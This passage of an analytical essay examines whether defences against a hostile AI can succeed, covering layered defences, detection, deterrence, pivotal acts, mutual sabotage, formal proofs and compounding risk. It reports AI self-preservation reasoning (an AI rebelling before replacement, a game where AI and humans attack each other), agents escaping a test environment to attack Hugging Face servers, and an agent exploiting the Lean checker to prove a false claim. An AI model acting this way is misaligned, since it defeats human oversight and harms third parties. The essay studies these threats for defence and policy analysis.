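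By definition, a defender that loses any domain "sufficient for takeover" has lost overall, so small risks in each domain can add up to a large one. If there are five such domains and the defender has an independent 95 per cent chance of holding each, it has only a 77 per cent chance of holding them all. With ten domains, that chance falls to 60 per cent. Even if the defender has a 99 per cent chance of holding each of the ten, its chance of holding them all is about 90 per cent. An undiscovered technology could add an eleventh domain in which the defender has prepared nothing.

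The theorem does not establish which domains are sufficient for takeover, though, and defenders can change which ones are. Breaking into every computer in a country might be enough if those computers run its water, food supply and weapons. If staff can run the waterworks by hand and the weapons are not connected to any network, the same breach gives the attacker much less. A pathogen that kills half the people in crowded cities may not be enough if the survivors have masks and food and can keep the power on. Fallbacks and stockpiles are valuable even when they do not stop an attack, because they can force a hostile AI to win in several domains instead of one.

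### Five layers of defence

Within one domain, defenders usually combine several imperfect protections. Safety engineers compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that whatever gets through one slice is likely to hit the next. Against a pathogen, the layers might be security at laboratories, early detection, clean air, masks and drugs. If there are five layers, each stops 90 per cent of the attacks that reach it, and they fail independently, the share that gets through is

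0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 1 attack in 100 uses a method that defeats all five layers, and the other 99 meet them as before. The share that gets through is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 in 100. That is a thousand times worse, although each layer taken alone still stops about 89 per cent of all attacks. Someone who measured the layers one by one would hardly notice the problem.

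| Defence | Share of attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Five independent layers | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same five, when 1 attack in 100 defeats them all | about 1 in 100 |
| A sixth layer that stops 90% of ordinary attacks but has the same weakness | about 1 in 100 |
| A sixth layer that stops half of all attacks, including those that defeat the other five | about 1 in 200 |

Against an unknown weapon, defenders gain more from adding a different kind of defence than from improving the ones they have. Even a good extra layer is almost worthless if it shares the weakness of the existing layers, while a mediocre one that works differently can halve the risk. For example, if a verified control program, an encrypted alarm and a secure software update all rely on the same signature method, an attacker who can forge signatures can defeat all three. Forged signatures would not affect a valve that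 only a person can turn.

When an attacker has technology the defender lacks, it is much harder to assume that layers of defence fail independently. Engineers estimate independence from past failures and from tests, and both involve only known attacks. If 1 attack in 100 defeated every layer, testers would need to try about 300 attacks from the same mix for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one that did. They cannot include an undiscovered weapon in their tests, so a perfect test record is little evidence that the layers would stop one.

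The calculation also assumes that attacks arrive at random, but a hostile AI would choose its attacks. If it had a method that defeated all five layers, it would use that method every time and almost always get through. The risk then depends mainly on how likely it is to have such a method, so the argument again depends on premise 2. Independent layers still make such a method harder to find, because the hostile AI needs either several discoveries or one that overcomes several unrelated obstacles.

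The protective AI could be a weakness that all the layers share. If one system designed the filters, wrote the proofs, monitored the sensors and planned the stockpiles, a blind spot like KataGo's could affect all of them. Several protective AIs might share the blind spot too, since, as the researcher Abram Demski pointed out in reply to Buterin, companies would train them with similar methods and data. To keep the layers varied, people might need to design and test some of them without any AI, even if an AI could have produced a more efficient version.

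## Detecting, deterring or stopping a hostile AI before it strikes

If a weapon can get past every layer of defence, the defender has to deal with the hostile AI before it uses the weapon. Premise 5 of the objection is that nobody does. The premise fails only if somebody finds the preparations in time and acts on them, gives the AI a reason not to attack, or stops anyone from building the AI.

### What a hostile research programme would need

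A hostile AI needs computers to run on, and a great many to do research quickly. To develop a physical weapon, it also needs materials, somewhere to experiment, and robots or human accomplices. Any of these could reveal it.

Large-scale computing is the easiest activity to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading AI projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The best chips also come through a fragile supply chain that powerful states could block for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to verify where chips are and to use AI to help inspect data centres.

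A chip count measures how much computing power somebody has, but reveals much less about how they use it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that new algorithms, new designs and better use of data may matter as much as hardware and are much harder to see from outside. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it needed far less hardware than its American rivals. A hostile AI could also run on stolen or rented machines inside an ordinary data centre, where its work would look like any other customer's.

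Laboratories and materials are easier to monitor when the weapon is known. Governments look for enriched uranium because they know bombs need it. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a known pathogen, but the check may miss a sequence that is dangerous for a reason nobody has discovered. If nobody has foreseen the weapon, governments and companies can only look for general signs, such as unexplained purchases, money or electricity use.

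AI is making such signs easier to find. *AI and ISR*, an essay on intelligence and surveillance, describes how programs that recognise patterns in satellite images, underwater sound and intercepted signals can now track things that used to be hidden by noise. Such programs might reveal a hidden factory, but they might also reveal the missile submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends.

Time also helps defenders, because a conspirator who must stay hidden for years has to avoid detection throughout, and a single trace can be enough to expose the plan. Richard Bejtlich, a computer security specialist, called this the intruder's dilemma in 2009. Bigger operations leave more traces. If outsiders have a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing a research programme, they have a 46 per cent chance of noticing it within one year and an 84 per cent chance within three. If the monthly chance is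 1 per cent, those figures fall to 11 and 30 per cent. Each human accomplice raises the monthly chance, since any of them might talk.

These sums treat each month as an independent chance to detect the AI, which overstates the odds of detection if the AI has found a way of hiding that works every time. A defender who finds nothing for three years cannot easily tell whether a hostile AI is absent or well hidden. Better monitoring also gives the hostile side more reason to invest in hiding, so a detection method that works today may stop working without anyone noticing.

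### Bostrom's surveillance remedy

In the paper that introduced the urn of inventions, Bostrom applies this reasoning to a world where a few people anywhere could destroy civilisation with easily available means. The police would have to stop almost every attempt, which they could do only by watching everybody. Bostrom imagines each person wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could send help or the police.

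Such a surveillance system would severely restrict liberty. Nobody could have a private conversation, organise a protest unobserved or break an unjust law, and whoever controlled the system could use it to stay in power permanently. Bostrom acknowledges such dangers and does not claim that the world should build the system now. False alarms would also be a burden. If the system monitored eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, it would produce 8,000 false alarms a day.

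Monitoring people with neck cameras would work better against home-made nuclear bombs, Bostrom's example, than against a hostile AI. A camera can catch a person assembling a bomb or an accomplice collecting a parcel. It would not detect a program designing a weapon on a server, so the authorities would have to monitor computers as closely as people. A hostile AI that broke into the surveillance system would also have access to everyone's location and plans.

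### When an attack pays

Detection can prevent attacks that it never has to stop, if the attacker fears the consequences. Suppose a successful attack brings a gain *G*, and an attacker whom somebody detects and stops suffers a penalty *L*. If the chance of detection is *d* and staying peaceful is worth nothing either way, an attack pays only if

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*.

With *d* at 0.2 and a penalty ten times the gain, the left side is 0.8*G* and the right side is 2*G*, so a calculating attacker does not attack. The attacker no longer expects a net gain once *d* reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*), which here is only one in eleven. Security specialists call this situation an attacker's dilemma. Even a defender who misses most attacks can deter them, provided the penalty is heavy.

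The penalty must also fall on the right party. As *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) explains, an attacker multiplies the penalty by the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker. In the example, if investigators name the culprit in only 30 per cent of the cases they detect, the expected penalty drops from 2*G* to 0.6*G*, and the attack becomes worthwhile again. More sensitive alarms don't always solve this, because they can lead investigators to blame the wrong party more often.

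If *L* is near zero, only certain detection deters an attack, and a hostile AI might well have an *L* near zero. The threat of prison would not deter it. If the penalty is deletion, an AI with hidden copies loses one copy and continues elsewhere. An AI that expects its operators to shut it down anyway has no more to lose by attacking than by waiting. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this would be the normal situation of an AI whose goals differ from its owner's, because the law treats the AI as property and the owner has good reason to replace it with one that does the job better. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* cites a similar point by the philosopher Toby Ord, that a model facing replacement within months cannot wait until it is sure of victory, so it may rebel at the first real opportunity.

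Deterrence is more likely to work against a hostile AI that serves a human, since the human can go to prison and usually wants to stay alive. It may also work against an AI that already has a comfortable position to lose.

Nuclear powers deter each other by making sure that they can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the calculation for a state considering a first strike. If the strike costs *I* to carry out, has a chance π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and brings retaliation worth *D* if it fails, it pays only when the prize is greater than

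(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*)/π.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 910 when the strike has a 10 per cent chance of working. When the chance is 90 per cent, a prize of 13 is enough. The paper argues that a race to AGI has no equivalent of a retaliatory strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. A hostile AI with an unmatched technology might be in the winner's position even if it was behind in everything else.

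### Giving an AI something to lose

If a threat fails because the AI has nothing to lose, people could give it something to lose. Salib and Goldstein develop this idea with a simple game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by, for example, shutting the AI down or retraining it. The numbers in the game are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
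|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and the humans are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for the humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

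Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would resolve the conflict between humans and AI systems. Humans could not credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems grew more powerful, and modest changes in the payoffs could bring back the conflict. They recommend giving AI systems the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then, for instance, trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use on its own goals. Both sides would gain from each trade and would lose all future trades if either attacked.

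In the table, attacking a peaceful partner is profitable unless trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't ensure it. The parties also can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue over the breach.

Salib and Goldstein limit the scheme to AI systems of moderate power, and accept that a vastly stronger one might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. One decisive weapon could put a moderately capable AI in the same position. There is also little to trade with an AI that wants humanity dead or works for someone who does.

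Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why a bargain might fail even when both sides would prefer one. It starts from a standard model in which war destroys part of what the sides are fighting over. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent, and the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 24 per cent of the total to the AI (0.3 × 0.8) and 56 per cent to humanity (0.7 × 0.8), so any deal that gives the AI between 24 and 44 per cent is better for both than fighting.

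The two sides cannot reach a deal if they disagree enough about who would win. If the AI puts its chances of winning at 60 per cent, it will refuse any offer below 48 per cent, which is more than the humans will give. Goldstein expects such disagreements because tests measure AI abilities poorly and no AI has fought a war against people. A secret technology would widen the disagreement, because only the AI would know about its weapon, and it could not prove its strength without giving the humans a chance to prepare.

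A deal can also fail when the balance of power is about to change. If the AI's chance of winning will be 80 per cent next year, it could then demand at least 64 per cent of what is at stake, leaving humanity 36 per cent at most. Humanity could expect 56 per cent by fighting now, and an AI that understands this may strike first. Goldstein compares the situation to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor before Iraq could build a bomb. An off-switch is particularly hard to bargain over because accepting one weakens the AI. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow, measuring them better, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions.

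### Pivotal acts

Some people conclude that the only safe way to defeat a hostile AI is to prevent anyone from building it. One proposed way to do this is a *pivotal act*, a single action large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one, typically carried out with the first trustworthy AI. Yudkowsky's example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI systems.

The argument for such an act depends on what kinds of weapons remain to be discovered. Suppose at least one is easier to use than to stop, and a clever attacker could make it cheaply and in secret. The attacker chooses the weapon, so the defender's advantage against every other weapon would not help. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but they could not do the same with a weapon that required only a small laboratory and the right idea. Even if no such weapon is within reach today,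 the next generation of AI systems might discover one. On these assumptions, a defender that waits for an attack, or even for visible preparations, will lose.

The argument rests on strong assumptions. Nobody has shown that a cheap, secret and unstoppable weapon is possible, and mirror bacteria, the best-studied candidate, do not yet exist. The argument also supports only the conclusion that hostile AI should be prevented by some means, not that one laboratory should do it by force.

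In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agrees that humanity may need to change course but objects to one institution planning to do it alone. Critch argues that a laboratory known to be planning to destroy everyone else's chips would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would have to recruit people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its managers would have to worry that one of those recruits might leave with a copy of the AI and use it to pursue a different idea of the greater good. Critch also thinks developers will be able to demonstrate alarming AI abilities before they have a superintelligence, and could use those demonstrations to persuade governments to regulate.

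Critch's alternative is a *pivotal process*, in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change. He imagines, for example, an "AI immune system" in which the internet would be much more secure and a network of devices could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Different governments would build and install the devices in their own territory.

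Yudkowsky replied that the description sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the system's controllers would remain friendly to their citizens. He said he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another commenter doubted that the network could be secure, because software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for a rogue AI to hack.

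Yudkowsky's questions are fair. Sharing the work among many states does not remove the need for force against those that refuse, though it does change who authorises it. A country is more likely to accept inspections that its own parliament has approved than an attack by a foreign company, and public rules would provoke less panic among rivals than a secret plan. However, negotiations among dozens of governments could take years, which might be too slow if AI were improving quickly.

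*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a middle course. Herd hopes that whoever first controls a trustworthy AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, offer to share the benefits so that other governments agree, and have the AGI enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. This would still give whoever is first a great deal of power.

### Cautious operators and lawful machines

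The operators of a protective AI might never permit it to carry out a pivotal act, even if it could. Byrnes doubts that people would trust even a good AGI, and expects responsible operators to be reluctant to use one aggressively. Suppose a protective AI reports that a foreign laboratory is about to release a hostile system, and proposes to disable the laboratory's computers tonight. The operators cannot check its reasoning in time, and if it is wrong, they will have committed a crime, and perhaps an act of war, against innocent people. Careful operators, the kind one would want in charge of such an AI, would probably refuse unless they knew it was trustworthy, even if it was.

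Byrnes thinks the only measures that might work are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, build a friendly AI that its operators could not overrule, or, after an AI had caused a catastrophe, build a huge defence system against all AGIs. He thinks none of these is likely to happen. An AI that nobody can overrule would be a disaster if its makers had misjudged it.

The strength of the argument depends on who the operators are. A company with lawyers and shareholders would probably hesitate, but governments have sometimes attacked based on a suspicion, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

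The law would restrain the protective AI even if its operators were willing to act boldly. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* considers several legal forms it might take. As a private security company, it could protect its clients' computers but do little outside them. As a police force, it could act only after somebody had broken the law, and only on its own state's territory. As an army, it could act abroad at the risk of starting a war, but normally could not act against its own state's citizens. As a secret service, it might go further, although being discovered could also start a war.

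A hostile AI can break into servers, empty bank accounts, and bribe or blackmail people anywhere. It can also exploit gaps in the defenders' powers, for example by preparing in a country with weak police. If it could gain power without committing any crime, perhaps by persuasion alone, a lawful police AI would have no grounds to stop it. The hostile AI's owner might not cooperate either. Some owners would want their AI to take over, and others would not believe it was dangerous.

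Obeying the law lets a protective AI use public money, ask companies for their records, speak to the public with some credibility and call on the authorities of other countries. Legislators could also widen its powers, for instance by allowing it to isolate a suspicious system for 48 hours while a court considers the evidence. But rules that let it act on slight suspicion would also let it act against ordinary people, and legislators are unlikely to pass them before they take the danger seriously.

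### Mutual sabotage between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under this system, no state tries to dominate the world through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals might start with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. No company may do these things, so the proposal relies on states being willing to do them.

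MAIM is meant to prevent the dangerous technology from being developed, whereas nuclear deterrence punishes an attack after it has happened. MAIM therefore does not need a victim who survives to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja add that it does not need attribution either, because the prospect of losing a project deters states no matter who would sabotage it. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Such a recursion could produce a hostile AI by accident or give one state an overwhelming lead, and mutual sabotage, if it worked, would help to defeat premise 5 in both cases.

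Arnold's main criticism is that states could not see each other's progress well enough. The work is spread over many laboratories, an advance might come too quickly for spies to report it, and each side has reason to hide or understate what it has. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the results. A state might miss a real breakthrough and lose everything, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a threat and start a war.

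Even good intelligence would lead to many attacks on harmless projects if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose agencies assess 1,000 projects, of which 20 are dangerous. If they recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others, they will suspect 18 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones. If they attacked every project they suspected, nearly three-quarters of the attacks would hit harmless projects, and two dangerous projects would continue.

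Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their proposal. They want rivals to inspect each other's data centres, discuss which activities they would not tolerate, and begin with mild sabotage as a warning. They also expect that AI systems improving AI would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, leaving time to respond. Their case for inspections is reasonable, but inspections require a state's consent, which it has less reason to give the more it has to hide.

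Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter an ambitious state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observed that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. An ambitious state therefore risks almost nothing extra by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state down, since it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

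MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a determined state from making progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert interference, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat, because the milder steps meant to come first would no longer work.

Mutual sabotage also requires a concentrated target. It could stop a state's project while the system still needed a few enormous data centres. Once a hostile AI had copied itself to machines in many countries, bombing the place where it began would accomplish little, and its former owner might be as eager to stop it as everyone else.

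## Whether any defence can guarantee victory

A defender who may fail to stop a hostile AI in advance, and may not survive its attack, will want a guarantee. People use "guarantee" to mean three different things.

A *mathematical proof* shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. If the assumptions are true, the conclusion has no exceptions, however clever the opponent is. A *very high probability*, such as 99.9 per cent, makes exceptions rare but still possible. A *promise about every possible future* means that the protective AI wins whatever anybody discovers, with no exceptions and no assumptions.

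Nobody can honestly guarantee that a defence will win, because the guarantee would have to cover physical effects that nobody knows about. A very high probability of winning may be good enough, but it is hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that a defence fails less than once in 1,000 contests, its operators would need to see it win about 3,000 in a row against the kinds of opponent it will face. A proof that the defence works would need no such trials, which makes it attractive to a defender that cannot risk a single loss.

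### Shannon's proof and the Venona project

The one-time pad shows that a proof of security can hold against an opponent of any intelligence. The pad is a list of random numbers that the sender and receiver share in advance. The sender adds one number to each character of the message, the receiver subtracts it, and both destroy the numbers they used.

Suppose a general wants to send a receiver either 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait", and an eavesdropper thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of an attack. The general and the receiver have secretly tossed a coin. If it landed heads, the general sends the true digit, and if it landed tails, the other one. The eavesdropper intercepts a 1. This happens if the general means "attack" and the coin landed heads (probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), or if the general means "wait" and the coin landed tails (probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). The chance of an attack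 is therefore 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15), or 70 per cent, the same as before the interception. Even an eavesdropper with a faster computer or a better mind could learn nothing about the plan from the intercepted digit.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) called this property perfect secrecy and proved that it is possible even against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. It requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a pad must be as long as all the messages it encrypts combined. Most people therefore use methods with short keys, whose security depends on an unproved belief that some mathematical problem is hard. The lattice results of November 2026 showed how new mathematics can weaken such a belief.

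Shannon's proof applies only if the pad is random, secret and used only once. If the general used the same coin toss for two messages and the eavesdropper intercepted a 1 each time, the eavesdropper would know the two messages were the same. If the general reused a longer pad, subtracting one intercepted message from the other would cancel the pad's numbers and leave the difference between the two originals, from which a patient analyst can often recover both.

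Soviet diplomats and spies used one-time pads during the Second World War. According to the Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, an NSA overview, the manufacturer produced about 35,000 duplicate pages under the pressure of the German advance on Moscow. It sent the copies to widely separated users to reduce the danger. The US Army had been collecting the messages since 1939 but made no serious attempt to read them until February 1943, because its analysts believed the system was unbreakable.

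That October, Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving as an army lieutenant, found signs that the Soviets had reused some pages. The analysts still had to break the code underneath, and first read parts of the spies' messages in 1946. One of the messages listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. By the time the project, later called Venona, ended in 1980, analysts had read at least part of about 3,000 messages and identified over 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence.

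Shannon's theorem was true throughout, and the Americans read only messages whose pads did not meet its conditions. The NSA's *Venona Story* explains that the agency's translations marked passages as "unrecoverable" where the Soviet mistake had not affected them.

### What a proof about software leaves out

Engineers can also prove things about programs, even though a program may face infinitely many inputs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain how a short proof can cover them all. The engineer looks for an *invariant*, a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out the disaster. Suppose a pump's pressure setting starts at 5, and the program carries out a change only if the new setting is 10 or less. Then no sequence of commands can raise the setting above 10.

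The proof covers the setting but not the pump, so a broken valve could raise the pressure without changing the setting. The team behind seL4, the verified operating system core, lists such gaps in *What the Proofs Assume*. It explains that the proof of confidentiality, which shows that secrets do not leak between programs, holds only for the channels in the team's model of the hardware. The team knows that the model omits some channels, including leaks through timing.

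A timing leak can let one program pass a secret to another even though the operating system forbids them to communicate. The two programs take turns on one processor, which keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. To send a 1, the first program fills the cache with its own data, and to send a 0 it leaves the cache alone. The second program measures how long its own work takes. If the work is slow, the digit was a 1. Neither program has touched the other's memory, so a proof about memory access does not cover the leak.

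Researchers cannot always fix such a leak in software. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors his colleagues examined lacked instructions for clearing some of these hidden stores, which made some timing leaks impossible to close. A newer experimental processor has the missing instructions, and the team is now extending the seL4 proofs to cover timing. Researchers can therefore extend a model to cover something it omits, but only once they know about the omission.

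Even if the model of the hardware is complete, a proof of safety can be unreliable for other reasons. Kang and Kim list four conditions for relying on one. The program that checks the proof must work correctly, the underlying mathematics must be consistent, the definition of safety must capture what people mean by it, and the model must match the system in use. In 2026, the makers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, repaired several flaws that AI systems had helped to find. An OpenAI agent had exploited one of them to get Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. Anyone who can get a checker to accept one false statement can use it to prove anything, including that an unsafe program is safe.

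A mismatch between the model and the real system is more dangerous, because an opponent will look for one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment it had tested and validated but not proved secure. The agents got out through a component that supplied software packages and had limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. A proof that OpenAI's monitor blocked every forbidden action it observed would not have helped, because the agents left by a path the monitor did not cover.

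A proof covers only attacks that fit its model, and an unmatched technology may fall outside it. Within the model, a proof rules out even attacks that nobody has thought of. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, recommends verification because it can remove whole classes of flaws at once. A defender gains most from proofs that rest on few assumptions, especially assumptions that people can check for themselves, such as that nobody has printed the same page of a one-time pad twice.

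### Cohen's theorem about viruses

Some impossibility results seem to show that defence must fail. The best known is Fred Cohen's proof, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs.

The proof starts by supposing that a perfect virus detector exists. A programmer could then write a program that contains a copy of the detector and runs it on the program's own code. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing harmful. If the detector classifies it as safe, the program infects other programs. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

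The difficulty extends beyond this trick. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since the eighteenth century, is true. In a test, the program checked every even number up to about two million without performing the forbidden action, but a larger number could still trigger it.

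Cohen's theorem rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm, so it does not show that defence fails in practice. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector that labels every program a virus misses no viruses. That detector would be useless, but a defender can accept some false alarms to miss fewer viruses. Cohen suggested this in the same text as the theorem.

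Alternatively, the defender can run only approved programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can have a list that it can check completely and that includes every program it must allow and no forbidden ones, provided it does not have to allow every safe program. Linux already uses this type of checker for small programs that extend the core of the operating system. The checker admits a program only if it can prove the program safe. This approach also blocks some useful programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on very small models of programs, the simplest list approved 72 per cent of the safe ones with three states but only 47 per cent of those with five.

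Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs. Of those whose behaviour he could determine, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. Programs that defeat a detector are therefore rare among random programs, but a hostile AI would write them on purpose. Against it, a list of approved programs is safer than a detector. However, the list protects only the computers the defender controls, so the hostile AI can still run anything on its own machines.

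Cohen also observed that for any virus, some detector can catch it, and for any detector, some virus can evade it. So the outcome depends on which side can study the other's latest move and respond in time. The self-contradicting virus works only because its author has a copy of the detector, just as the adversary that beat KataGo had a copy of KataGo.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Even a very high probability of winning can be too low if the defender has to win again and again. If the chance of defeat is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes defeat almost certain eventually.

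The result is very different if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it is 1 per cent a year for the first decade, half of that for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. The chance of surviving for ever is

0.99¹⁰ × 0.995¹⁰ × 0.9975¹⁰ × …

Each factor is closer to one than the last, and the product settles at about 82 per cent. The yearly risk never reaches zero, but the risks add up to only 20 per cent over all time, half of that in the first decade.

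| Yearly chance of defeat | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1%, halving every decade but never below 0.1% | 78% | 32% | 0% |
| 1% in year 1, a half of that in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | 95% | 93% | 0% |

Lasting safety therefore requires the risk to fall fast enough, but not to be zero. The exact condition is that the yearly risks add up to a finite total and that defeat is not certain in any single year. In the last row the risk falls towards zero too slowly, so its total grows without limit and the probability of surviving for ever is zero. Even so, the chance of survival would take far longer than the present age of the universe to fall to one half. For any period that people can plan for, that row is better than the one that settles at 82 per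 cent, because most of the danger comes early in both.

The third row is more worrying because the risk falls quickly at first but then levels off at one in a thousand a year. Few people would notice a risk that small in a lifetime, but it leaves only a one-in-three chance of surviving a thousand years.

These figures do not require the years to be independent. Each yearly risk is the chance of defeat given that the defender has survived so far, so it can already reflect what the defender has learned. But the risk falls over time only if something lowers it, such as better defences, fewer hostile AIs or fewer surprises.

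### When the surprises run out

Technological maturity, the state in which somebody has found nearly every feasible technology, could reduce surprises because a hostile AI would have little left to discover first. In the race model, if only ten decisive technologies exist, the defender runs only ten races. The 43 per cent risk in the starting case is then the total for all time, not for each year. If new decisive technologies kept appearing at a steady rate, the cumulative risk would keep rising.

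It would be difficult to know when maturity had arrived. A new discovery would show that it had not, but any number of years without one could mean that researchers had stopped looking in the right places, rather than that they had found everything. Kang and Kim describe the same asymmetry in software, where a single successful attack proves a system unsafe but no number of passed tests proves it safe.

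A mature world could still favour attack. Neither side could surprise the other with an unknown technology, but if some weapon had no affordable counter, as in Bostrom's example of easy nuclear bombs, everyone would know how to make it. The risk could then stay constant, as in the first row of the table. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that even a defender with better AI models would struggle. At maturity, the defender would not have that advantage, because nobody could improve on the models everyone already had.

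Maturity therefore makes a defender safe only if the final set of technologies favours defence, or if trustworthy parties control what an attacker would need. Nobody knows what that set contains. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it favours defence enough to eliminate the risk, and otherwise a risk of 1 per cent a year remains, a world that reaches maturity has about a 68 per cent chance of surviving the next century and a 50 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

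### From "no guarantee" to "do not rely on defence"

A protective AI may still be worth relying on without a guarantee of victory, since the attacker has no guarantee either. A hostile AI cannot be sure that its weapon will work, that nobody has noticed its preparations, or that the defender has not already found a counter. The protective AI might also be the one that gets lucky and discovers a technology its opponent cannot match. However, the attacker could still have the better chance, because it may need to succeed only once, while the defender must succeed every time.

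Every alternative to defence can fail too, including a worldwide halt to AI development. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio supports international treaties but explains how they could fail. Countries need a common interest in the treaty and a way to verify that others comply, and verification is hard because software is easy to alter and hide. Monitoring chips instead would fail if somebody found a way to train powerful AI with far less computing. That discovery would itself be a technology that others lack, so a halt is open to the same objection as protective AI.

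A halt, surveillance, deterrence and doing nothing also come without a guarantee, so the lack of one is not enough reason to reject defence. People can also combine policies. A halt that held for a while would give them time to build a defence, which they would badly need if a secret project broke the halt. Bengio recommends layering many measures for this reason, although layers that share a weakness can all fail together.

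### Bengio's case for precaution

A stronger argument against relying on defence is that an irreversible loss justifies a much stricter standard than an ordinary one, even if that standard is short of certainty. A company that loses money on one product can make it back on the next, and people who survive a failure can learn from it, but nobody recovers from human extinction. A one-in-a-hundred chance of failure may therefore be unacceptable when everyone's survival is at stake, even though it may be excellent for a new product.

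Bengio doubts that a majority of good AI systems would reliably defeat a minority of rogue ones, because the rogue systems could choose the kind of attack that most favours the attacker. For example, they could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, without the fear of infection that restrains human armies. He therefore argues that people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

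Critics compare such reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should govern what people do. Bengio replies that the chance is not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm from AI at 5 per cent. The argument also does not need an infinite loss. Treating extinction as infinitely bad would make the decision harder, because every policy with any risk of extinction would have the same infinite expected loss, and a 1 per cent risk would rank no better than a 50 per cent risk.

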